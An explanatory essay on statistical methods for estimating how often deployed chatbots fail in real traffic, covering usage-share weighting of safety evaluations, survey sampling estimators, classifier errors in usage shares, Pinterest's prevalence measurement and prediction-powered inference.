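# Weighting AI evaluation results to match deployment traffic: what survey sampling and trial transportability support

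## The question and a running example

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in a piece of text, called a prompt, and produces a response. Before releasing a model, a company tests it on prompts that could lead to a harmful response, such as a request for help with a weapon or a message from someone thinking of suicide. Companies publish the results of these safety evaluations in documents called system cards.

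A typical evaluation result is that a model responded badly to 5% of the test prompts. This nearly always differs from the percentage of users' requests that will get a bad response, because the test prompts are much harder than ordinary ones. Developers know roughly what people use their models for, so they could try to correct for the difference by computing the failure rate separately for each kind of request and then averaging those rates in proportion to how common each kind is in real use. Pollsters make a similar adjustment when their sample contains too many pensioners.

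### What an evaluation measures

An *evaluation set* is the collection of prompts or tasks on which testers run the model. People usually write or select these items rather than drawing them at random from actual use. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1 with results on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic reported that the response did not facilitate the requested harm for 94.67% of prompts when the model ran on its own, and for 99.53% when it ran with the standing instructions it carries on the claude.ai website. The instructions alone therefore cut the failure rate about elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%. A failure rate belongs to a model in a particular configuration, so the rate for the bare model is weak evidence of how often a product with further safeguards fails.

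The *grader* decides which responses count as failures. It may be a person but is often another language model working from a written instruction. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They fixed the grading instruction for each type of misbehaviour in advance, and the grader judged only the tested model's last reply in a conversation.

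The *graded failure rate* is the share of responses that a fixed grading procedure marks as undesired. It is a proxy for harm, and the two can differ widely. Anthropic deliberately grades its harmful-request evaluation strictly to catch more kinds of failure. In one scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 declined to name a requested injection dose, then gave specific details on making an injection safer. Many similar responses actively discouraged drug use, but the grader still flagged them for the procedural detail. A response can also pass the grader and still help somebody do damage. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 published safety tests and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions. They object that such measures get confused with real-world outcomes, even though halving a toxicity score does not necessarily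 halve the harm.

*Deployment traffic* is the set of requests that a released system receives from its users over a stated period, along with context such as earlier turns of the conversation. People outside the company mostly care about this traffic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the purpose of risk evaluations as inferring how a model will behave after deployment on queries nobody has seen yet.

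### Why hard cases fill the evaluation set

Developers can test a model on a random sample of its traffic to learn how it behaves in deployment, but they have good reasons to run other tests too. Williams and colleagues distinguish two goals that most evaluations serve at once. One is to see how a model responds under stress, in situations that are very unlikely to arise in use. The other is to learn which misbehaviours will occur after release and how often. Random sampling suits the second goal much better than the first. One of the misbehaviours they tracked in traffic from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 model replies. A random sample of 2,000 replies would contain 0.7 cases of it on average, and about half of such samples would contain none. A tester who wants to study that behaviour closely, or check whether a fix has worked, needs prompts that provoke it.

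Easy tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations representative of challenging examples from real use. OpenAI introduced this set because its earlier, standard tests were nearly saturated: models passed almost everything, so their scores were too similar to distinguish them. It built the new set around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Selecting prompts on past failure raises the failure rate by design, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18.

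Without the warning, a reader could badly misread the scores. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the model passed 70.3% of the challenging prompts on gore and 82.7% of those on hate. OpenAI picked these prompts for their difficulty and ran them without the additional safeguards around the product, so the failure rates of 29.7% and 17.3% don't describe ordinary use, where they would be alarming.

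Public test sets are skewed in the same way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the user queries. A second measure, based on meaning, gave nearly the same ratio. The benchmarks could still be good tests of hostile use if they resemble what attackers send, but the paper makes no claim about that resemblance.

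OpenAI has published one rough correction for the mismatch. For its fairness test, the company wrote more than 600 conversations in which the user gives a name more common among men or among women, and a grader looks for harmful stereotypes in how the replies differ. OpenAI describes the prompts it chose as an order of magnitude more difficult than standard traffic, so it divides the result by ten and reports 0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Using a single divisor assumes that every prompt is equally unrepresentative, which can hardly be true of 600 different prompts. Weighting by category refines the same idea by letting the correction differ between categories.

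### Four statistical terms

An *estimator* is a rule for turning data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Its *bias* is the average of its guesses over many repetitions of the data collection, minus the true quantity. An unbiased estimator has zero bias. Its *variance* measures how widely the guesses scatter around their average. A *95% confidence interval* is a range computed from the data by a method that captures the true quantity in 95% of repetitions.

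Adding more prompts of the same sort reduces variance but not bias, so bias needs a different remedy. A confidence interval that accounts only for variance will narrow around the wrong number as you add prompts.

### One set of results, two answers

Suppose a developer sorts the requests to its chatbot into four categories. Everyday requests make up 90% of traffic, questions about health 8%, messages from people in emotional distress 1.8%, and hazardous requests, such as those about weapons, 0.2%. These fractions are the *usage shares*, written $W_h$ for category $h$. The developer's evaluation set has 2,000 prompts, most of them from the rare and worrying categories.

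| Category | Usage share | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 90% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Health | 8% | 400 | 8 | 2% | 0.16% |
| Emotional distress | 1.8% | 600 | 30 | 5% | 0.09% |
| Hazardous | 0.2% | 800 | 160 | 20% | 0.04% |
| All | 100% | 2,000 | 199 | 9.95% | 0.74% |

The unweighted answer counts every prompt once:

$$\frac{1 + 8 + 30 + 160}{200 + 400 + 600 + 800} = \frac{199}{2{,}000} = 9.95\%.$$

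The weighted answer takes the failure rate within each category, written $\hat{p}_h$, multiplies it by the usage share and adds up the products:

$$\sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h = 0.90 \times 0.5\% + 0.08 \times 2\% + 0.018 \times 5\% + 0.002 \times 20\%$$

$$= 0.45\% + 0.16\% + 0.09\% + 0.04\% = 0.74\%.$$

The first answer implies 9,950 failures per 100,000 requests, and the second implies 740. Both use the same 2,000 responses and the same grades. The unweighted rate also has weights, of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, but these are just the proportions in which the developer happened to collect prompts, and nobody chose them with traffic in mind. If the developer had written another thousand hazardous prompts and the same 20% had failed, the unweighted rate would have risen to about 13%, even though the model and its users had not changed, while the weighted rate would have stayed at 0.74%. This stability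 is an advantage of weighting and explains much of its appeal.

Yu and colleagues recommend essentially this calculation. They multiply the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by the prevalence of that kind of prompt in real conversations. They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For self-harm, the model failed to refuse 2.2% of prompts and the prevalence was 0.05%, which gives about one failure in 100,000 queries. For sexual content, the figures were 15.2% and 5.93%, which give about 900 in 100,000. (The paper prints about 120 in 100,000 for sexual content and 1,150 for violence and extremism, but its own inputs give about 900 and 150.) Across the four categories in their illustration, the failure rates differ by at most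 a factor of nine, while the correct products differ by a factor of about 800. Each product corresponds to one row in the last column of the table above.

Everyday requests contribute 0.45 percentage points of the 0.74% weighted failure rate, or about 61% of it, and that contribution comes from one failure among 200 prompts. If the grader had passed that response, the estimate would have been 0.29%, and if it had failed one more everyday response, the estimate would have been 1.19%. One failure on an everyday prompt moves the weighted rate as much as 1,800 failures on hazardous prompts, so the rate is much less precise than one would expect from a test with 2,000 prompts. The 160 hazardous failures, which dominate the unweighted rate, add only 0.04 percentage points.

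The 0.74% also does not measure expected damage, because it counts a clumsy answer to an everyday question and usable help with a weapon as one failure each. A developer may reasonably care more about the 0.04% than about the rest combined, but that is a judgement about severity, and the estimate measures only frequency.

### When would 0.74% be right?

Two older bodies of theory deal with samples that do not mirror the population of interest. Survey sampling treats the population's values as fixed and only the selection of the sample as random, as *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) explains. The statistician knows each unit's chance of selection, so she can weight the unit by the number of population units it represents and get an unbiased estimate without assuming anything about how the units resemble one another.

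Transportability theory developed around medical trials, whose participants are seldom a random sample of the patients doctors will later treat. It provides methods for extending a trial's result to people who were not in it, under explicit assumptions about how they compare with the participants. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) is a central paper, and *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) surveys the field.

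Weighting by usage looks like a case of either survey weighting or transportability. It multiplies results by population shares, as survey statisticians do, although a usage share is not the probability that a given request entered the evaluation set. It also applies results from test cases that people chose to a different population, as transportability does.

To put the question exactly, let $q_h$ be the graded failure rate that the model would have on the real requests in category $h$. The rate in traffic is then

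$$R = \sum_h W_h\,q_h.$$

The developer knows the shares $W_h$ from usage data but does not know the $q_h$, so the weighted estimate uses the evaluation's own rates of 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 20% instead. Bias is a property of the rule that produced the 0.74%, not of the number itself, because it refers to an average over repetitions. Judging whether the rule is biased therefore also requires specifying what would be repeated, which could be drawing a new sample of prompts, asking the same staff to write new ones, or only generating new responses to the old ones.

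Under what conditions is 0.74% an unbiased estimate of $R$? Does a sampling procedure that the developer carried out guarantee those conditions, or do they rest on an assumption that somebody has to defend?

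## Which traffic, which period and which unit: the rate to be estimated

The rate $R$ is a share of requests, so a person who sends 1,000 requests counts a hundred times as much as a person who sends ten. This weighting suits some purposes better than others. Someone who asks for a chatbot's "real-world harm rate" may want to know how often a reply goes wrong, how many people receive a bad reply, or how many bad replies the chatbot gives in a week. These questions have different answers even for the same traffic and grades.

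### One week of traffic, several rates

A *turn* is a user's message and the model's reply. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in one week. Of these, 990 are light users who have 10 turns each, and 0.1% of their turns fail. The other 10 are heavy users who have 1,000 turns each, and 1% of their turns fail.

The rate *per turn* is the number of failed turns divided by the number of turns:

$$\frac{990 \times 10 \times 0.001 + 10 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.01}{990 \times 10 + 10 \times 1{,}000} = \frac{9.9 + 100}{19{,}900} \approx 0.55\%.$$

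The rate *per user* is the share of users who meet at least one failure during the period. If turns fail independently of one another, a user who sends $n$ turns with failure rate $p$ gets through the week unscathed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The expected share of users who do not is

$$\frac{990\,(1 - 0.999^{10}) + 10\,(1 - 0.99^{1{,}000})}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{9.86 + 10.00}{1{,}000} \approx 2.0\%.$$

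A rate *per conversation* also depends on how people divide their turns into conversations. For example, light users might have conversations of 5 turns and heavy users conversations of 20.

| Rate | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Per turn | Failed turns ÷ all turns | 0.55% |
| Per conversation | Conversations with at least one failure ÷ all conversations | 4.1% |
| Per user | Users who meet at least one failure in the week ÷ all users | 2.0% |
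| Per week | Expected number of failed turns in the week | 110 |

The heavy users account for 91% of the failures but only about half of the people who encounter one. The per-user rate also depends on the period, so it means very little when quoted without one. If everyone keeps using the system in the same way, the per-user rate is 4.9% after four weeks and 41% after a year, while the per-turn rate stays at 0.55%.

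The 2.0% also depends on failures being independent. If the ten or so failures among light users all fell on one person, only 1.1% of users would encounter a failure. An evaluation made of separate prompts contains no information about this clustering, so a developer cannot convert its per-turn rate into a per-user rate without further data.

The best rate to estimate depends on the harm. For bad advice to people in distress, it seems natural to count the people affected. For help with weapons, the total number of usable answers matters more than the share of users who received one, because most victims are not users.

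Usage shares also have to be measured in the same unit as the rate. Suppose heavy users send 50% of the turns, hold 20% of the conversations and make up 1% of the users. If replies fail 0.1% of the time for light users and 1% for heavy users, weighting by share of turns gives the overall rate at which replies fail, 0.55%. Weighting by share of conversations or users would understate that rate, giving 0.28% or 0.11%.

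Published usage studies differ in the unit they sample or count. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled conversations and picked one message at random from each, so a message in a long conversation was less likely to be selected than one in a short conversation. OpenAI's later data series, Signals, samples uniformly over messages. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, this change led to some variations in the reported shares. For languages, OpenAI counts users active in a seven-day window rather than messages.

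Turns are becoming less comparable as models take on longer tasks. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), a recurring study of how people use Claude, found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the chat and Cowork products, but the median session in Claude Code, a tool mainly for programmers, contained a single human prompt. If 1% of such tasks fail in either case, the failure rate per turn is about 0.08% in chat and Cowork and 1% in Claude Code.

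### How developers measure usage

Developers estimate usage shares by running automatic classifiers over samples of their logs. For Signals, OpenAI has a language model remove personal details from the text and separates the messages from the accounts. A small model, GPT-5 mini, then assigns each message to preset categories, with up to ten earlier messages as context. OpenAI samples 100,000 messages a month and weights them so that each day counts in proportion to its share of the month's traffic. Anthropic similarly puts set questions to Claude about anonymized transcripts, as described in the January edition of the Index (Anthropic, 2026).

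Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, and that use outside work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article on the study, gives the shares of the three topics as 28.3%, 21.3% and 28.1%, based on 1.58 million messages sent between May 2024 and July 2025. A new feature can shift this mix. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put multimedia requests at 7.8% of messages, up since the release of a new image model in April.

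Anthropic sorted Claude chat and Cowork conversations by what they produced. Explanations accounted for 17%, documents and reports for 15%, and guidance for 11%.

A safety evaluator would choose hardly any of these categories. OpenAI publishes seven broad topics, none of which is specific to hazardous requests. Practical Guidance combines health with tutoring and how-to advice, and Self-expression combines personal reflection with greetings and role play. A developer can build a classifier to detect hazardous requests and run it on its own logs. As Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains, outsiders must rely on the analyses that companies choose to publish or on public datasets, which skew toward casual use. So the usage shares that people call "known" are mostly known only in the sense that the developer could find them out.

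Traffic shares also vary from day to day. Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people turned more to emotional support and medical questions. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

How much would this matter to the developer whose weighted rate was 0.74%? Suppose that the shares of health and distress messages both rise by half at weekends, at the expense of everyday requests. The weighted rate becomes 0.84%. That is a small change for the total, but the number of failures in distress conversations per 100,000 requests goes up from 90 to 135. (Changes in traffic between one model release and the next raise a further problem.)

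### Traffic that the samples miss

Survey statisticians call the list from which they draw a sample the *frame*. If the frame leaves out part of the population, even a sample that represents the frame perfectly can misrepresent the population. Usage studies draw on logs that have large gaps, many of which exist to protect privacy.

| Source | Traffic sampled | Traffic left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Signals | Messages from individual ChatGPT accounts | Enterprise accounts; users who opted out of training; users who say they are under 18; deleted conversations; deactivated or banned accounts |
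| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude conversations, Claude Code, and requests that other software sends directly to Anthropic | Software requests that reach Claude by other routes |
| Williams and colleagues | ChatGPT turns from users who allow their data to improve models | Temporary Chats; employees; enterprise accounts; requests from other software; Codex, the programming tool; conversations with file attachments |

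OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, also excludes Codex, so it probably underrepresents business and technical use. The exclusion of banned accounts and deleted conversations is more worrying for a safety estimate. A company may well have banned an account because of what its owner asked for, and a user may delete a conversation for much the same reason. The data also exclude minors, who are the subject of some of the most serious concerns about chatbots.

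A small gap can have a large effect on a rare category. Suppose that hazardous requests make up 0.2% of the traffic in the frame, that the frame misses 1% of all traffic, and that 10% of the missing part is hazardous. The true share is then

$$0.99 \times 0.2\% + 0.01 \times 10\% \approx 0.30\%,$$

half as much again as the measured share. Nobody outside the companies knows whether 10% is a realistic figure, and sampling more messages from the same frame would not help to find out.

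### Why classifier errors distort small shares most

With 100,000 messages, sampling error is a minor problem even for rare categories. A true share of 0.2% would yield about 200 messages and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17% to 0.23%. OpenAI's public files add more uncertainty by rounding shares to three decimal places, so a published 0.002 could mean anything between 0.15% and 0.25%.

Misclassification is worse. Let $W$ be the true share of a category, $s$ the fraction of its messages that the classifier recognises, and $f$ the fraction of all other messages that it wrongly adds. The measured share is

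$$W' = sW + f(1 - W).$$

When $W$ is small, nearly all the traffic lies outside the category, so even a tiny $f$ can produce more false positives than there are true members. This can happen with a classifier that seems accurate, such as one with $s = 90\%$ and $f = 0.5\%$.

| True share | Measured share | Measured ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 25.6% | 0.9 |
| 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.2 |
| 0.2% | 0.68% | 3.4 |
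| 0.05% | 0.54% | 10.9 |

The last row is no extreme case, since 0.05% is the prevalence of self-harm that Yu and colleagues took from WildChat.

A developer who knows $s$ and $f$ can correct the measured share with $W = (W' - f)/(s - f)$, but the answer is very sensitive to $f$. For the measured share of 0.68%, a false-positive rate of 0.5% gives the correct 0.2%, but assuming a rate of 0.4% gives 0.31% and assuming 0.6% gives 0.09%. Estimating $f$ to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 19,000 hand-labelled messages from outside the category, which should come from the same traffic that the developer is measuring. OpenAI compared its classifiers with human judgements on WildChat conversations, which protects the privacy of ChatGPT's users, but a classifier's error rate on one population may not hold on another.

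The weighted total is much less sensitive than its parts to how the traffic shares are measured. If the developer in the running example measured the hazardous share as 0.68% instead of 0.2%, and the everyday share as correspondingly lower, the weighted failure rate would rise only from 0.74% to 0.83%, but the hazardous contribution would more than triple, from 0.04 to 0.14 percentage points. Usage data of ordinary quality may therefore be good enough to estimate an overall failure rate but inadequate for a statement about weapons.

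### From a graded failure to harm

A graded failure is an event in a transcript. For harm to follow, someone usually has to read the reply and act on it, and the outcome has to be worse than it would have been without the model. Most evaluations don't measure the probability of any of these steps.

Yu and colleagues propose to write the steps out as a product:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{failure rate} \times \text{prevalence} \times \text{severity}.$$

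Here "prevalence" covers both how often the relevant requests occur and how often a failure leads to a real loss. The worked example is the yearly cost of copyright claims for a platform with 1,000 daily users who send about ten queries each. The example concerns *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | Assumed size of the platform |
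| Share that are jailbreaks about copyright | 1% | Share of WildChat queries with a known jailbreak pattern |
| Share of those that succeed | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo on the copyright prompts in HarmBench |
| Share of successes that lead to a payout | 0.2% | 3,944 US lawsuits a year ÷ about 2 million takedown notices |
| Loss per payout | $31,591 | 202 US damages awards, 2011–2020 |

The first three factors give 219 failures a year. The fourth reduces these to 0.44 payouts a year, or about one every two years, and the fifth converts that to about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power of ten and get roughly $10,000. They present this as an illustration of the method, not a forecast.

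The second factor is the weak one, as they acknowledge. It should be the share of queries that are jailbreaks *and* concern copyright, but no reliable figure exists for how many jailbreaks concern copyright, so this usage share is missing even for the category chosen as the worked example. They instead use the share of queries that are jailbreaks of any kind. This probably overstates the risk, because many jailbreaks have other aims, though it also misses people who ask for a paywalled article without a jailbreak. If one jailbreak in a hundred concerned copyright, the yearly cost would fall to about $140.

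Two other factors are doubtful. Takedown notices are sent only when somebody notices an infringement, and most copyrighted text in a private chat goes unnoticed, so the chance of a payout per failure is probably well below 0.2%. The loss per payout, however, is too low. Yu and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the awards, which gives a typical award, but an expected cost requires the mean. If the logarithms follow a bell curve with the spread they report, the mean award is about $400,000, and the yearly cost is nearly thirteen times higher.

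Multiplying by the amount of use can also change which system looks worse. In a second illustration, Yu and colleagues estimated the monthly "potential-harm burden" of chatbot replies to US teenagers from assumed usage, the severity of each scenario and how far replies fell short of good practice. For suicide attempts that resulted in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had about 14 times the burden because the calculation used market shares of 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. The calculation also included 20 times as many of these interactions for ChatGPT, so the burden *per interaction* was about 40% higher for Claude.

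## What design-based inference guarantees, and where it already applies to AI traffic

A developer can estimate how often a released system fails without assuming that any request resembles any other. It draws a random sample of replies from its logs, grades them, and weights each grade by the inverse of that reply's probability of selection, which the developer knows because it designed the sample. This is *design-based inference*, the survey approach that treats only the selection of the sample as random.

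### An estimate that assumes nothing about the failures

Take the log of all $N$ replies that a chatbot gave in one week. Statisticians call such a complete, countable collection a *finite population*. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the grading procedure marks reply $i$ as a failure and 0 if it does not. The failure rate in the log is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

The developer selects replies at random, possibly with unequal chances. The *inclusion probability* $\pi_i$ is the chance that reply $i$ enters the sample, and the *design weight* is $1/\pi_i$, so a sampled reply that had a 1-in-500 chance of selection stands for 500 replies. In a *probability sample*, the developer knows every $\pi_i$ and none is zero.

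Hansen and Hurwitz suggested in 1943 that units with a lower chance of selection should count for more, as Zhao (2026) recounts in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, turned the idea into the estimator that now bears their names. Let $I_i$ be 1 if reply $i$ is in the sample and 0 otherwise. The estimator adds up the weighted failures and divides by $N$, and the proof that it is unbiased takes three lines:

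$$\hat{R}_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{I_i}{\pi_i}\,y_i$$

$$E[\hat{R}_{HT}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{E[I_i]}{\pi_i}\,y_i$$

$$= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i}\,y_i = R.$$

The second line holds because each $y_i$ is a constant, so averaging over repeated draws affects only $I_i$. The third holds because the average of $I_i$ is $\pi_i$ by definition. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* has the same proof for a population total. No step depends on where the failures are, so the estimator would still be unbiased if they all came from one user, or from a kind of request nobody had thought of.

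For example, suppose the log holds 1,000,000 replies and an automatic classifier flags 10,000 of them as risky. The developer selects each flagged reply with probability 20% and every other reply with probability 0.2%, so the weights are 5 and 500. The draw yields 2,000 flagged replies, of which 300 fail, and 1,980 others, of which 12 fail. The estimate is

$$\frac{300 \times 5 + 12 \times 500}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.75\%.$$

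The unweighted failure rate in the sample is 7.8%, about ten times the weighted estimate of 0.75%. The weighted estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier makes it noisier because more of the grading effort goes to harmless replies.

### Dividing by the weights instead

The weakness of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is its variance. If the developer selects each reply independently of the others, the variance is

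$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}\,y_i^2,$$

which grows quickly as the inclusion probabilities shrink. In the example, the 95% confidence interval is 0.75% plus or minus 0.34 percentage points, and the 12 unflagged failures account for nearly all of that width.

*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) gives an extreme case. Ten units all have the outcome 1, so the true mean is 1. Nine have an inclusion probability of 0.5, and the tenth has a probability of 0.00001. If the sample contains four of the nine, the IPW estimate is 0.8. If it also contains the tenth, the estimate is about 10,000.

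The Hájek estimator avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights in the sample rather than by $N$:

$$\hat{R}_{H} = \frac{\sum_{i} I_i\,y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i} I_i/\pi_i}.$$

When the rare unit enters the sample, its huge weight now appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the estimate stays at exactly 1. However, this estimator has a small bias. In *Worth Weighting?*, Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) give an approximation of the bias that is inversely proportional to the expected sample size. In the chatbot example, it comes to less than 0.0001 percentage points.

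Statisticians usually prefer the Hájek version when the sample size is random, when the outcomes are similar to one another, or when units with high outcomes are less likely to be selected. Safety teams reverse the last condition by sampling most heavily where they expect failures. The choice of estimator then makes little difference for a low failure rate, and in the example the two standard errors differ by less than 1%. It matters a lot if the developer reports the *pass* rate. The Horvitz-Thompson interval for the pass rate is about plus or minus 4.3 points, thirteen times as wide as for the failure rate, because the number of ordinary replies in the sample varies by chance and nearly all of them pass. The Hájek estimates of the two rates always add up to 100% and have the same error.

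### Why a log can meet the premises

The proof rests on four premises, and all of them concern things that a developer controls.

| Premise | How a log can satisfy it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| A list of all units | The log is the list | Deleted or excluded conversations |
| A random draw | A random number generator selects replies | Staff review the replies that users complain about |
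| Known probabilities above zero | The developer wrote the selection rule | A filter that skips low-risk replies altogether |
| Outcomes fixed before the draw | The model has already replied | A change of grading instruction partway through |

A language model used as a grader may give different verdicts on the same reply. The developer can then define $y_i$ as the grader's average verdict over many attempts. Grading each sampled reply once still gives an unbiased estimate, as long as the grader's randomness is independent of which replies the developer sampled.

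Many companies review conversations without meeting these premises. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that conversations often reach human graders because of a complaint, an automatic flag or a reviewer's curiosity, and they show in an experiment that adding more labels does not remove the resulting bias. Sampling conversations at random is not much harder to organise. OpenAI already samples 100,000 messages a month to measure what people use ChatGPT for, and grading the replies to those messages would give a design-based failure rate for the accounts in that sampling frame.

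### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has run such a system every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system estimates the share of views that go to posts violating a given policy. The posts come from users rather than a chatbot, but Pinterest faces the same statistical problem of estimating a rate for all its traffic when violations are rare and grading costs money.

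For each post, Pinterest knows the number of views that day, $C$, and a risk score $s$ from its existing safety models. It draws posts with probability proportional to

$$C \times (s + \epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive constant that keeps every viewed post's probability above zero. A language model then grades the selected posts against instructions that policy experts have reviewed. Finally, Pinterest divides each post's views by its selection probability and takes a ratio of totals, as in the Hájek estimator. The views cancel, which leaves

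$$\hat{R} = \frac{\sum_j Y_j/(s_j+\epsilon)}{\sum_j 1/(s_j+\epsilon)},$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if the language model judges the $j$-th selected post to be a violation. A violating post with a score of 0.5 thus counts as 2, and one with a score of 0.01 counts as 100. The risk score affects how often a post comes up for grading but does not influence the verdict. If Pinterest replaces its risk model, the estimate should become more or less precise without moving systematically, and the company checks this by running the old and new scores side by side.

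Across three policy areas, sampling by views and score together yielded 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations per graded post as sampling by views alone. The language model cut grading time about fifteenfold and the cost more than tenfold. Its accuracy on posts labelled by experts was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy. With 10,000 to 100,000 graded posts a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in a violation rate.

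Pinterest keeps the violation rates confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with anything. The evidence that the system is unbiased consists of the mathematics and a simulation with 300,000 artificial posts, 0.5% of which were violations. Across 500 repeated draws at each sample size, the average error was negligible.

Dobi and colleagues also report that a few selected posts with large weights can swing a day's result, especially when violations are very rare. For many policies, most of the day-to-day movement comes from ambiguous grading and shifts in topic rather than from sampling error, so grading more posts would not help. They found that violation rates correlate only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports, which suggests that an AI company should not rely on complaints to track its failure rate either.

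A chatbot developer could use almost the same design. Each reply normally has one reader, so the factor $C$ drops out and the developer would sample replies in proportion to $s + \epsilon$.

### Combining a cheap grader with an expensive one

Pinterest treats the language model's verdict as the outcome. A developer that trusts only human verdicts could have a language model grade the entire log and people grade a small random sample of it. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sets of grades.

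Suppose an AI grader marks 1.2% of the million replies as failures. People grade a simple random sample of 2,000 and find 12 failures, or 0.6%. The AI grader had marked 20 of the same 2,000, or 1.0%.

1. Start with the AI grader's rate for the whole log, 1.2%.
2. For each reply in the sample, subtract the AI grade from the human grade, and average the differences: $(12 - 20)/2{,}000 = -0.4\%$.
3. Add the two numbers: $1.2\% - 0.4\% = 0.8\%$.

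With $y$ for the human grades, $\hat{y}$ for the AI grades and a bar for an average, the estimator is

$$\hat{R}_{PPI} = \bar{\hat{y}}_{\text{log}} + \left(\bar{y}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{\hat{y}}_{\text{sample}}\right).$$

The result is higher than the 0.6% from human grades alone because the sample had a smaller share of AI-marked replies than the full log, and so probably a smaller share of failures. The estimator is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the AI grader is, because the difference in brackets is a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the grader's average error.

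The precision does depend on the grader. With grades of 0 and 1, each disagreement between the AI and human graders adds about as much variance as each failure adds to the ordinary estimate. If both mark the same 10 replies as failures, the human graders mark 2 more, and the AI grader marks 10 others, there are 12 disagreements and 12 failures. The AI grades then don't improve precision, and the interval extends 0.34 points to each side with or without them. An AI grader that agreed with people 99% of the time would make the estimate less precise, because disagreements would be more common than failures.

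A tuned version, known as PPI++, solves this problem by deciding how much to rely on the AI grades:

$$\hat{R}_{\lambda} = \bar{y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat{y}}_{\text{log}} - \bar{\hat{y}}_{\text{sample}}\right).$$

$\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the AI grader. The best value is the covariance of the human and AI grades divided by the variance of the AI grades. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows that this value makes the variance $1 - \rho^2$ times that of the human-only estimate, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and AI grades. In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.5 and $\rho$ is 0.64. The estimate becomes 0.7%, plus or minus 0.26 points, which is as precise as a human-only estimate from about 3,400 replies.

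### The same formula in 1976

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) finds that these formulas are identical to ones in survey statistics. The original PPI method is the *difference estimator* that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, and PPI++ is the *generalized regression estimator*, in which $\lambda$ is a regression coefficient. Survey statisticians typically predicted outcomes from census data or administrative records, and AI researchers use a language model's output, but the correction works the same way.

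The connection is useful because survey statisticians have long known how the correction can go wrong. Suppose a developer compares two models and uses the same average error to correct the AI grader's results for both. If the grader overstates failures by 0.5 points for one model and by 0.1 points for the other, the estimated difference between them will be off by 0.4 points, no matter how many replies people grade. Mozer recommends a separate correction for each group, which is standard practice in surveys.

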